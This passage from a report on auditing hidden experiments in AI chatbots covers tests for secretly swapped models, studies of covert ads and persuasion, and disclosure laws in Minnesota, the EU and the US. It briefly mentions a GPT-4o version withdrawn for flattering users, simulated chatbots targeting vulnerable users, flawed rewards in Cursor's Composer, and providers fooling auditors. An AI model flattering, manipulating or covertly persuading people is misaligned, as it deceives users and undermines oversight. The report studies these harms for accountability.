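The formula fails if panel members are not eligible for the test. Anthropic's April test covered about 2% of new customers, so a panel of existing subscribers of any size would have had no chance of finding it. If ten panel members had opened new accounts during the test, the chance of finding it would have been about 18%. To reach 95%, the organizers would have needed to know when the test was running and have 149 new customers on the panel during that time. A company that tests only in one country, or only on phones, creates the same problem.

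Even an eligible panel may not recognize a hidden change that reaches its members. If 2% of users receive a variant, a panel of 149 would include about three of them, too few for their complaints alone to stand out from ordinary variation. The organizers would need to collect replies from every member and compare them systematically.

### Testing whether a model has changed

Researchers have developed such comparisons for APIs, which let software send requests to a model on a company's servers. Several companies may offer the same model, and any of them can save money by secretly serving a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights less precisely.

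Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a question about two piles of text. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model. The test then counts how often two replies to the same prompt have the same character or token in the same position, and calculates

distance = similarity within pile A + similarity within pile B − 2 × similarity between the piles.

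Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match in 30% of positions on average, and two replies from the API match in 34%. If a reply from the copy and a reply from the API match in 22% on average, the distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.20. If the two models were the same, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. To check whether the distance could be due to chance, the auditor can pool the replies, randomly split them into two new groups many times, and count how often the distance between the groups is at least as large.

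In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced text that differed from the published model's. Each audit cost less than $1. Together AI, a company Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

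#### Cheaper alarms

To find out when a model changes, an auditor has to repeat the test often. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made this much cheaper in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) by using the probabilities that some APIs report for each possible next token. They sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months, compared the average probabilities from one day to the next, and found 37 suspected changes. In tests on models they had altered themselves, the method could often detect a single step of further training.

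Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, supplied these probabilities. The method also cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware or software. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for access to the model's probabilities. Its method looks for prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first words, so that even at the least random setting it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of the two words.

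Each check used three replies to each of five prompts. Three replies to an evenly tied prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of a change, but agreement on all five would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days, counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, and found changes in eight services. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. The method failed on two other services that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the model's first word.

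#### Providers that try to hide a change

A dishonest provider could recognize an auditor's prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this tactic with prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. The provider could also use the cheaper model for only some requests, which Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examine in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*.

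Partial substitution is harder to detect because honest providers' replies also vary with their choice of system prompt and randomness settings. An auditor who raises the alarm threshold to tolerate this variation may miss a real substitution. To address this, TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest settings tend to shift all the replies together, so the method corrects for the overall shift and then counts the replies that are still unusually surprising.

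When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. Two older tests never detected a substitute in the comparable trials after the company adjusted them to tolerate the same honest variation. The method's false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on 26 services that appeared to be honest. But it almost never detected one substitute, an older version of the same model, under ordinary user settings. It also requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used on most of the best-known chatbots.

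Passing such a test is weak evidence that a provider is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing on services that resell access to well-known models, and warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested and does not certify the provider.

#### Why chatbots are harder to test

An A/B test on a chatbot may change only the system prompt, for example by adding a 40-line limit on plans. *API-TAIL* treats different system prompts as honest variation, so similar methods would tend to ignore such a test. Model equality testing could detect the change, but it would also react to harmless ones. If a developer retrained a model every few hours, as Cursor did with Composer, the test would raise constant alarms without showing whether the model was getting better or worse.

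Personalization is a further problem because these tests assume the auditor can draw many replies from the same source. Auditors can come close to this by using new accounts with no history, but they then miss any variant that only established users receive.

Even without personalization, false alarms would be a problem. Suppose an auditor tests 149 new accounts, about three of which have the variant, by comparing each with a reliable sample of the usual version. Each account sends enough prompts for the test to detect the variant 77% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. On average, the test would flag about two of the accounts with the variant and about seven of the other 146. The auditor could retest the flagged accounts if the company had not yet ended the experiment.

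### Ads and sales pitches that users miss

Users often fail to notice a change even when it is in the text they are reading. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product placements into its replies. They randomly assigned 179 people to versions with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. About half of those shown labeled ads still noticed no ads. Many participants saw brand names without recognizing them as advertising. One assumed the chatbot mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy.

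Participants using the more capable of the two models rated the chatbot more credible and helpful when it included unlabeled ads than when it had none. The researchers suggest that people mistook the links for sources. Each version had only about 30 users, so the exact ratings are uncertain. But a company choosing between versions by user ratings might well have picked the one with hidden ads. After learning about the ads, many participants called them manipulative or intrusive.

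*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured both what people chose and what they noticed. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better than the others on average. In the last column of the table, people who noticed no bias score zero, and everyone else's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored.

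| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral terms | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the sales pitch made it less effective, but it still worked far better than a high place in the search results. Labels did not significantly reduce the effect. Participants were choosing a free book, and most preferred a $1 bonus when the researchers offered to swap, so people might be more careful with a higher-stakes decision such as choosing a mortgage.

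An auditor could ask such a chatbot for recommendations thousands of times and count how often each title comes up. But a title might come up often because it is popular, so only a list of sponsors would show which recommendations someone had paid for.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could quietly change its users' politics, as the shopping results might suggest. In the study, 3,160 registered voters in three US states used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned some of them to a version that argued against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others kept the ordinary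 version, and some of that group had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the question had been a ballot proposal, the covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21.

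The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up UBI and mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered a mention, so the researchers added economic news and topic suggestions to everyone's version. Even then, 40% never encountered one. The rarity of mentions explains only part of the result, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still just 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained discussion.

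This helps reconcile the experiment with the book study. Someone who asks a chatbot for a book has already raised the subject, so the chatbot can promote something every time. People planning a trip rarely ask for political advice, so the chatbot has few chances to promote a political view.

The experiment is good evidence against the strongest fears about secret instructions, but it covers only one topic and one method. The researchers chose universal basic income because they thought opinions on it would be easy to move, and they expect smaller effects on more polarized issues. But the effect could be larger with a less restrained instruction or a model trained to persuade. The participants also knew they were in a study. A 1-point shift, if real, could still decide a close election.

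Participants with the covert version rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or continue using it. No individual could learn much from such a small difference. The researchers could detect it because they knew who had which version and could compare group averages, which an outside panel usually cannot do.

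Velez and colleagues argue that auditors could find covert persuasion because it has to appear in the chatbot's replies. If 3.4% of typical conversations mention universal basic income, a sample of 100 would have about a 97% chance of including at least one mention. But an ordinary chatbot also mentions it sometimes, so a single mention would not be enough to show covert persuasion. An auditor who did not know the topic in advance would also have to look for unusual patterns across every subject.

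### Do users need to agree to a test?

The best-known dispute over secret tests began in 2014, when Facebook published an experiment on emotions. For a week in January 2012, the company had hidden some positive or negative posts from the feeds of about 689,000 users. Those who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive words themselves. The effect was tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had tried to influence users' moods without asking them. Facebook had treated agreement to its general terms of use as consent. The journal that published the study later expressed concern that participants may not have been fully informed or able to opt out.

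Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) offer a partial defense of such tests in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one of their scenarios, a hospital wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the hospital would print it on every doctor's badge, others that it would hang posters in every room, and others that it would randomly try both and keep whichever worked better. Participants tended to rate the experiment as less appropriate than either policy alone, even though every patient would get one of those policies.

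Meyer and colleagues consider this reaction a mistake when nobody knows which policy is better. A company that makes an untested change for everyone also exposes people to an unknown risk, and it learns less because it has no comparison group. If Anthropic had capped all plans at 40 lines without a test, more users would have had short plans, and the company might not have discovered that the cap did little for usage limits.

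Other researchers dispute how often people object to experiments themselves. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) studied corporate experiments and found that people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked its worst variant. By that account, people were angry at Facebook mainly for manipulating moods, and would have objected just as much if the company had done it to everyone.

The defense applies only when each variant would be acceptable as a policy for everyone. It does not cover tests of hidden ads or covert political arguments, because people have good reason to object to those whether or not the company randomizes them. It also does not justify permanent secrecy. Telling users their variant during a test can change how they behave and spoil the comparison, but the company can tell them afterward.

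## Laws that reach experiments on users

Minnesota requires social media platforms to tell the public about their experiments after running them. European and U.S. federal regulators can demand much more information from companies, but the public sees little of what regulators receive. None of these laws gives outsiders a full record of the tests behind an AI assistant.

### What Minnesota requires

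Minnesota's legislature drew on an earlier report by the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, when it passed the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act in 2024, according to *Attorney General Ellison's report on social media's effect on young people* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2024). The act took effect on July 1, 2025. Ellison said that companies had tested addictive features on Minnesotans "effectively in secret", according to *'Speech-police regime'* (The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025).

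The text of the main section appears in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *325M.33 Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025). Each platform must describe on its website every "product experiment" it has run on at least 1,000 users. The description must include the experimental conditions, which in an A/B test are the variants. It must also give the results, for every condition, on how users viewed or engaged with content that:

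- users say is high or low quality;
- users say does or does not match their expressed preferences;
- violates the platform's policies.

The description of the conditions may be the most useful part. In the earlier hypothetical chatbot test, the public saw variant B but never learned that variant A existed. Under this law, a company would have to describe the variants it rejected as well as the one it released.

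The results that platforms must publish are much narrower. Suppose a platform tests a new feed on 20,000 Minnesotans. Time in the app rises by 4%, and the share of viewed posts that users call low quality rises from 10% to 12%. The platform would have to publish the second result but not the first, even if it launched the feed because of the first. The clause also omits retention, spending, sleep and mental health, and does not require the platform to name the metric behind the launch or explain its decision. If the platform never asked users about quality, it might have no such result to report, and the text does not clearly require it to start asking.

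If the clause had covered ChatGPT in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to report that users preferred the replies of HH, the version it later withdrew because it flattered users. That result would have made HH look good, but a detailed description of the variants might have warned readers by mentioning the new reward based on users' ratings.

Other parts of the section require platforms to report figures on how people use them, such as time spent and notifications received between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The figures must cover typical users and the heaviest users, up to the 99.9th percentile, which helps reveal heavy use that averages hide. But platforms do not have to report the figures separately for each variant, so the figures cannot show whether a particular test made heavy use worse.

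#### Which experiments count

The law does not define "product experiment". An A/B test fits the ordinary meaning, but it is less clear whether the term covers a gradual release that the company also measures, or a model that retrains on live use every few hours. A company might also try to divide one large test into several small ones.

The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *325M.31 Definitions* limits "user" to a person in Minnesota with an account, so the threshold appears to be 1,000 Minnesotans. Minnesota has about 1.7% of the US population, so a test on randomly chosen US users would need about 59,000 people to reach the threshold, assuming Minnesotans use the platform as much as other Americans. A test on a million people in other states would not count.

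The law covers platforms with more than 10,000 monthly active account holders in Minnesota (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *325M.32 Scope; Exclusions*, 2024). A platform with 50,000 users there could test a change on 500 of them (1%) without having to disclose it.

### Could the Minnesota law cover a chatbot?

A stand-alone chatbot probably falls outside the law. Under the definitions, a social media platform must let account holders create, share and view user-generated content, which must come from an account holder. A substantial purpose of the platform must be social interaction, personal networking or sharing such content. In a private conversation with ChatGPT, the user writes the prompts but the model writes the replies, and other users normally can't see either.

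The definition in Minnesota's law also excludes internet search providers. OpenAI could point to this exclusion for ChatGPT's search function. The European Commission has designated that function a very large online search engine, which brings ChatGPT under one of the EU's strictest laws but could help OpenAI argue that Minnesota's law doesn't cover ChatGPT.

The law is a better fit for services where users publish chatbots for one another. Character.AI, for example, lets people create characters and share them with other users. Sharing characters is arguably a substantial purpose of the service, though its lawyers could argue that the main activity is talking to a machine.

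Chatbots inside an existing social network are a stronger case. The experiments clause covers "all product experiments", and the law defines content broadly enough to include text that a user reads on the platform. Meta tested new versions of its AI characters on live users of Instagram and its other apps for seven days at a time. If one of those tests included 1,000 Minnesotans on Instagram after the law took effect, there is a good argument that Meta would have to describe it. But the law would require results about the quality of content, not about, for instance, whether someone had come to depend on a character.

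### The industry's objections

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Snap, sued to block the law on June 30, 2025. It mainly argues that platforms use ranking algorithms to make editorial choices, which the First Amendment protects. The complaint compares the law to forcing a newspaper "to reveal its editorial decision-making process", as quoted in MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*.

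Recent cases give this argument some support. The Supreme Court found in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that platforms engage in expression when they select and arrange posts under their own content standards. Later that year, a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The appeals court's ruling does not bind courts in Minnesota, which is in a different circuit.

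The First Amendment argument is weaker for many product tests. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court expressly left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. A platform that tests two notification schedules and keeps the one that brings more people back is not obviously expressing an opinion. But some tests involve editorial judgment, such as comparing two ways to handle political news. Minnesota's clause applies the same rule to both kinds of test.

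NetChoice also calls parts of the law too vague, including the phrase "quality of content". Jane Kirtley, a professor of media ethics and law at the University of Minnesota, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that such challenges have succeeded before, because people who don't know what a law prohibits may censor themselves. The law also doesn't define "product experiment", which adds to the problem. The legislature could fix this fairly easily by saying what counts as a test and how to count the users in it.

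Another objection is that the law would expose trade secrets. NetChoice says it would publicly disclose members' algorithms, which the group calls their "most valuable, closely guarded tools." That overstates what the experiments clause requires, since a company can describe what it changed without publishing its code. But a description could still reveal an unreleased feature to competitors or help spammers learn which changes hurt them. The clause has no exception for either case and does not let a platform give sensitive details to the state alone.

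NetChoice (2025) also objects that the law demands data from around the world. This is a reasonable reading of the requirement for usage statistics, which covers "all platform account holders". The objection is weaker against the experiments clause, which concerns users in Minnesota.

The Disruptive Competition Project's *Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark* objects to the bill as introduced, which it describes as imposing daily limits on engagement and a standard way to rank content. Section 325M.33 requires platforms to explain their own limits and ranking, but it does not prescribe either.

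### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

The attorney general may investigate and sue platforms, but Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *325M.34 Enforcement Authority* (2025) gives users no right to sue over missing disclosures. The experiments clause sets no deadline or format for describing a test and requires no outside check. Compliance is hard to judge because a reader who finds ten experiments on a platform's website cannot tell whether the company ran many more.

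Ellison's major cases against platforms rest on other claims. The state sued Meta in 2023, before the disclosure law existed. In its 2025 suit against TikTok, the state alleges that the platform's design features addict young people and that its virtual currency business is illegal, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026).

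The challenge to the disclosure law has moved slowly. In July 2026, NetChoice still listed the original complaint as the latest event in the case. Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025) identifies the judge as Nancy Brasel, who is also hearing NetChoice's challenge to another Minnesota law, which requires mental health warnings on social media. Both laws use the same definition of "social media platform", which NetChoice calls vague in its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), so a ruling on the warning law could also affect the disclosure law. The warning law was on hold in July, according to Hoggard's *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (2026).

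In May 2026, Minnesota amended its disclosure rules through the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*. Starting on July 1, 2027, platforms must also explain how they estimate users' ages, but the experiments clause is unchanged. The act also bans features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay on the accounts of children under 16. Davis (2026), in *Social Media Platforms; Minor Account Requirements*, explains that children and parents will be able to sue over violations of the new rules. A parent could then sue over autoplay on a child's account, but not over a platform's failure to publish a test of autoplay's effects. A separate bill, track.mn's *HF3980*, would require platforms to keep holdouts.

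### What regulators and researchers can get in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators and approved researchers access to internal data from very large platforms and search engines, which must also keep ad repositories and commission yearly audits.

Article 40(3) allows the European Commission or the regulator in the country where a company is based to require the company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Because this includes testing, a regulator could ask which variants a company compared and why it kept one. The Commission can also inspect a company's offices and order it to preserve documents.

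The Commission used some of these powers on X in January 2025, when it requested internal documents about the company's recommendation system and recent changes to it, and ordered the company to keep records of future changes through the end of the year. Such an order can preserve a record of how a system changed before investigators examined it. But the records go to the Commission, and confidentiality rules limit what it can publish.

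#### Vetted researchers

Article 40(4) lets outside researchers obtain non-public data. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can protect the data. They must also be studying "systemic" risks in the EU or the measures companies take to reduce those risks, which include serious harm to minors, elections, public health, and people's physical or mental well-being.

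A researcher applies to a national regulator for access to a company's data. If the regulator in the company's home country approves the application, it sends the company a formal request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides whether to change it.

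The detailed rules, which have applied since October 29, 2025, are in a delegated act, a regulation in which the Commission fills in parts of a law. Recital 12 of the act lists examples of data that researchers may request, including data on tests of new features before deployment and "the results of A/B tests". Unlike Minnesota's clause, the recital does not restrict those results to certain outcomes, so a researcher could ask for results on retention or time spent.

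But a recital is not binding on its own, and a company could argue that the recital's example covers tests before a feature's release but not a holdout that continues afterward. A request for "all A/B tests" would probably be too broad, because researchers must explain why they need the data for their study. To request a particular test, they must know that it took place. The delegated act requires companies to publish an overview of the data they hold, which may help, but it is much less specific than a list of experiments.

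Article 40(12) gives qualifying researchers a simpler right, which is to study data that is already public on companies' services. The Commission fined X partly for obstructing this access, and in October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made the process too burdensome. Requests for unpublished experiments may meet more resistance, because companies have stronger reasons to oppose them.

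ChatGPT's designation extends these powers only to the chatbot's search function. Suppose OpenAI tests a warmer system prompt on all conversations and finds that people return more often. A vetted researcher studying mental well-being might ask for the results, and OpenAI might reply that the rules cover only conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. If the company had measured only the overall effect, it would be hard to separate the effect of those conversations from that of the rest.

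### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act applies directly to AI models and systems, however many users they have. Its rules on outside evaluation, monitoring and consent mostly concern severe risks or high-risk uses such as hiring.

#### Outside evaluation and monitoring

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act itself does not require an outside evaluator. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access, including to source code.

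The Act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, they must keep monitoring the model and give enough outside evaluators free access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined.

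The code focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation could include a chatbot that strategically distorts the beliefs of a large population. That category would be harder to apply to a variant that is slightly too flattering, or that ends its replies with needless questions to keep people talking.

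Evaluators with access to models can also miss many product experiments, because a company can run them without changing the model. For example, Anthropic's 40-line limit on plans in Claude Code changed only how the product used the model, so an evaluator could have tested that model thoroughly without learning of the experiment.

#### Consent to testing

Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act require informed consent for some tests in "real-world conditions". Before the test, participants must be told its purpose, how long it will last and how to withdraw. The developer must also submit a plan to the authorities, and the test can normally last no more than six months.

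Ordinary A/B tests on chatbots do not fall under these rules. Article 60 covers tests of listed high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, before those systems go on the market. The tests must help establish whether the system complies with the Act. A company that tries a new greeting on ChatGPT users is testing a released product that is usually not high-risk, and the test is meant to show whether people like the greeting.

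The Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to monitor its performance after release, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the system keeps learning, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A hiring tool could therefore keep adapting within those limits without a new assessment or new consent.

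### The Federal Trade Commission's chatbot inquiry

The FTC has asked AI companies more directly about how they optimize their products. In September 2025, it sent orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders asked how the companies make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they measure and test for harm, especially to children and teenagers, before and after release.

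The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting a company of breaking the law. Companies must answer, so the agency can learn about tests that no user noticed. Their answers may also show whether a company looked for harm, which outsiders cannot tell from its products.

The public may wait a long time for the results. In December 2020, the FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies, including questions about how they measured and promoted engagement. It published a staff report in September 2024, almost four years later. A company could retrain its chatbot hundreds of times in that period. The report mostly described practices the companies had in common, and the FTC cannot publish trade secrets.

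### State laws on the largest AI models

SB 53, California's main law on advanced AI, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The report must summarize the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and describe the role of any outside evaluators. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who disclose certain dangers.

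SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An A/B test that made a million people slightly more dependent on a chatbot would not qualify. New York passed a similar law in 2025. The public can learn through both laws how developers plan to prevent disasters, but neither law requires developers to list experiments on users.

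### What lawsuits bring out

Lawsuits have revealed more about private optimization than most disclosure laws have. If a case survives the company's motion to dismiss, it can proceed to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The plaintiffs can request test results and staff messages and question employees under oath. Minnesota's case against TikTok survived a motion to dismiss in March 2026.

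Some evidence becomes public when a court unseals it. The advocacy group Tech Oversight (2025) lists findings from Meta's internal records. According to the list, Meta's growth team concluded in 2020 that making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default would lose the company 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. Tech Oversight says this was why Meta did not protect minors. The figure shows that Meta had estimated the commercial effect of a safety measure, but establishing the company's reasons would require the full decision record.

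US lawsuits can also reveal weaknesses in European disclosures. *Measuring Risk* (2026), a report from KGI, a Georgetown University institute, compares US court documents with the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok published under the Digital Services Act. The court documents included internal data on compulsive use, late-night use and unwanted contact from adults. Internal studies suggested that each company had classed millions of American minors as having "problematic use" or "objectively harmful usage". The European assessments largely left out such data. The companies may have given regulators more than they published, because the law lets them remove confidential information from the public versions.

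Plaintiffs can also use discovery to get records from chatbot companies. In November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to the *New York Times* and other publishers suing it for copyright infringement. The publishers wanted to search the conversations for copied articles. Plaintiffs suing over a harmful update could also request records of any A/B test that preceded it.

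But discovery is an unreliable way to audit a company. It covers only what is relevant to the legal claims, and protective orders can keep most of the material secret. Each side also selects the documents that help its case. The process is also slow. The states that sued Meta in 2023 settled in August 2026 for up to $17.1 billion and new limits on children's use, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). The settlement is a far larger consequence than any disclosure law has produced, but it came years after many of the decisions in dispute.

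### Access under each law

| Law or legal route | Who gets access | To what | Does it cover AI assistants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota 325M.33 | The public | Descriptions of experiments on at least 1,000 users, with three kinds of results | Probably not stand-alone chatbots; possibly those inside social networks |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(3) | The Commission and national regulators | Explanations of algorithms and how companies test them | ChatGPT's search function |
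| Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Data needed to study systemic risks, which may include A/B test results | ChatGPT's search function |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The AI Office; outside evaluators under the code | Models, documents and evaluations of severe risks | Yes, through the most powerful models, but not ordinary product tests |
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Authorities and test participants | Test plans for authorities; information and a choice for participants | Only high-risk systems before release |
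| FTC orders under Section 6(b) | The FTC | Answers about engagement, testing and harm | Companion chatbots from the companies that received orders |
| California's SB 53 | The public and the state | Safety frameworks, model reports and, for the state, incident reports | Yes, through the largest models, but not ordinary product tests |
| Discovery in US lawsuits | The parties, and the public if a court unseals the records | Evidence relevant to the claims | Yes, if someone sues and the case proceeds |

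## What an external auditor would need to see

In the cases so far, outsiders missed things that the companies' own records could have shown them.

| Case | Who chose the metric | Who held the raw data | How fast the system changed | What outsiders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's ad delivery | Facebook, within a goal the advertiser picked | Facebook | Within an hour in one test | How it scored each person |
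| Meta's housing ads | Meta and the Justice Department | Meta | While each ad ran | Lost reach, until researchers ran their own ads |
| 2020 election study | Meta and the academics | Meta | 63 emergency changes around the election | That the comparison feed had changed |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | OpenAI | Five major updates in a year | Staff warnings before launch |
| Cursor's Composer | Cursor | Cursor | As often as every five hours | Flaws in the reward, until Cursor disclosed them |
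| Instacart's price tests | Instacart | Instacart | Several prices at once | Which price was standard |

The company held the raw data in each case. Meta twice shared the choice of metric, but outsiders still didn't know what the metric left out or what else Meta had changed. An auditor therefore needs records of the whole optimization loop and some power to test it.

### An experiment register

An experiment register is a dated list of all the tests a company runs on users, with the variants, metrics, results and decisions. An auditor would use it to find out what the company tried before it settled on the current product.

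The register has to include abandoned tests. A company may drop a variant because it harmed people, because it was safer but less popular, or because it had a bug, and the released product looks the same in all three cases. Without the abandoned tests, an auditor also can't judge whether the winning variant did better only by chance.

The list of experiments would be long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of experts from online platforms and universities, estimates that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. No auditor could study them all, but a random sample would help a great deal. If 1% of 20,000 experiments have a serious fault, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the faulty ones.

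To find tests that the company left out of the register, the auditor has to pick random assignments from the software that assigns users to variants and look for the matching entries, because a sample from the register can't reveal what is missing from it.

### Launch metrics and decision memos

An auditor also needs to know what the company was trying to improve and what it gave up to do so. The auditor can't learn this from test results alone because, according to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms treat them as only one of several inputs to a launch decision. A decision memo would record the other inputs, along with who approved the change, which objections staff raised and why the approver overruled them.

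The company should name its launch metric before the test begins. Otherwise, it can pick a metric that improved by chance and present it as the goal.

An auditor would learn more from many memos than from a few. If an auditor found 40 tests in which return visits rose but accuracy fell, and the company had released the new variant in 34 of them, that would be better evidence of the company's priorities than its public statements.

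An auditor would also need to see the goals managers set for their staff. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals for recommendation systems, would require platforms to publish the metrics they use to evaluate the teams that build those systems. If a team's bonus depends on daily use, for example, its members have a reason to favor variants that increase use, even if the memo states a different goal.

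### Exposure logs

An exposure log records which users received which version of a system, and when. An auditor needs it to connect complaints to a particular version. Suppose 60 people report that a chatbot encouraged them to stop taking medication. If the log shows that 30 of them had a version that only 10% of users received, the auditor has a strong lead.

The log has to cover the software around the model as well as the model itself. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which the company changes that software but keeps the same model. For example, it might relax a safety filter, or send some users' questions to a different model at certain times of day. An auditor's results for the old configuration, though accurate, would not describe the product those users now have.

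### Results for subgroups and rare harms

An average over all users can hide serious harm to a few, such as the 2% of users whom a chatbot learned to single out in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

In *Social Media Harm Abatement*, Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a monitoring plan that courts could impose on social media companies. They ask for separate results for the heaviest users, such as the top 1% or 0.1%, and for larger samples of other high-risk groups. A sample that represents all users may contain too few of these people to detect harm among them.

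Auditors also need to know how the company counts harm. Lubin and colleagues contrast Facebook's report that only 0.08% of content views broke its bullying and harassment rules with surveys in which 11% of 13-to-15-year-olds reported being bullied within seven days. They attribute the gap mainly to company definitions that exclude much of what people experience as harmful. Part of the gap may also come from comparing a share of views with a share of people, because someone who views 1,000 posts a week would see 0.8 rule-breaking posts on average at Facebook's rate. An auditor would want the number of people affected as well as the share of views.

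An auditor can't inspect results for a harm the company never measured. Lubin and colleagues therefore propose that outside researchers survey users separately, asking some of the same questions as the company so that the two sets of answers can be checked against each other.

### Reward definitions and their history

The reward definition shows what behavior the developers encouraged during training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives an example from Facebook's news feed. Around 2017, the ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the weights in 2017 could at least have asked Facebook to justify them.

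The reward's definition needs dates, because an auditor investigating a past harm has to know which reward was active at the time. Gilbert et al.'s Reward Reports template has a field for the period when the reward is active.

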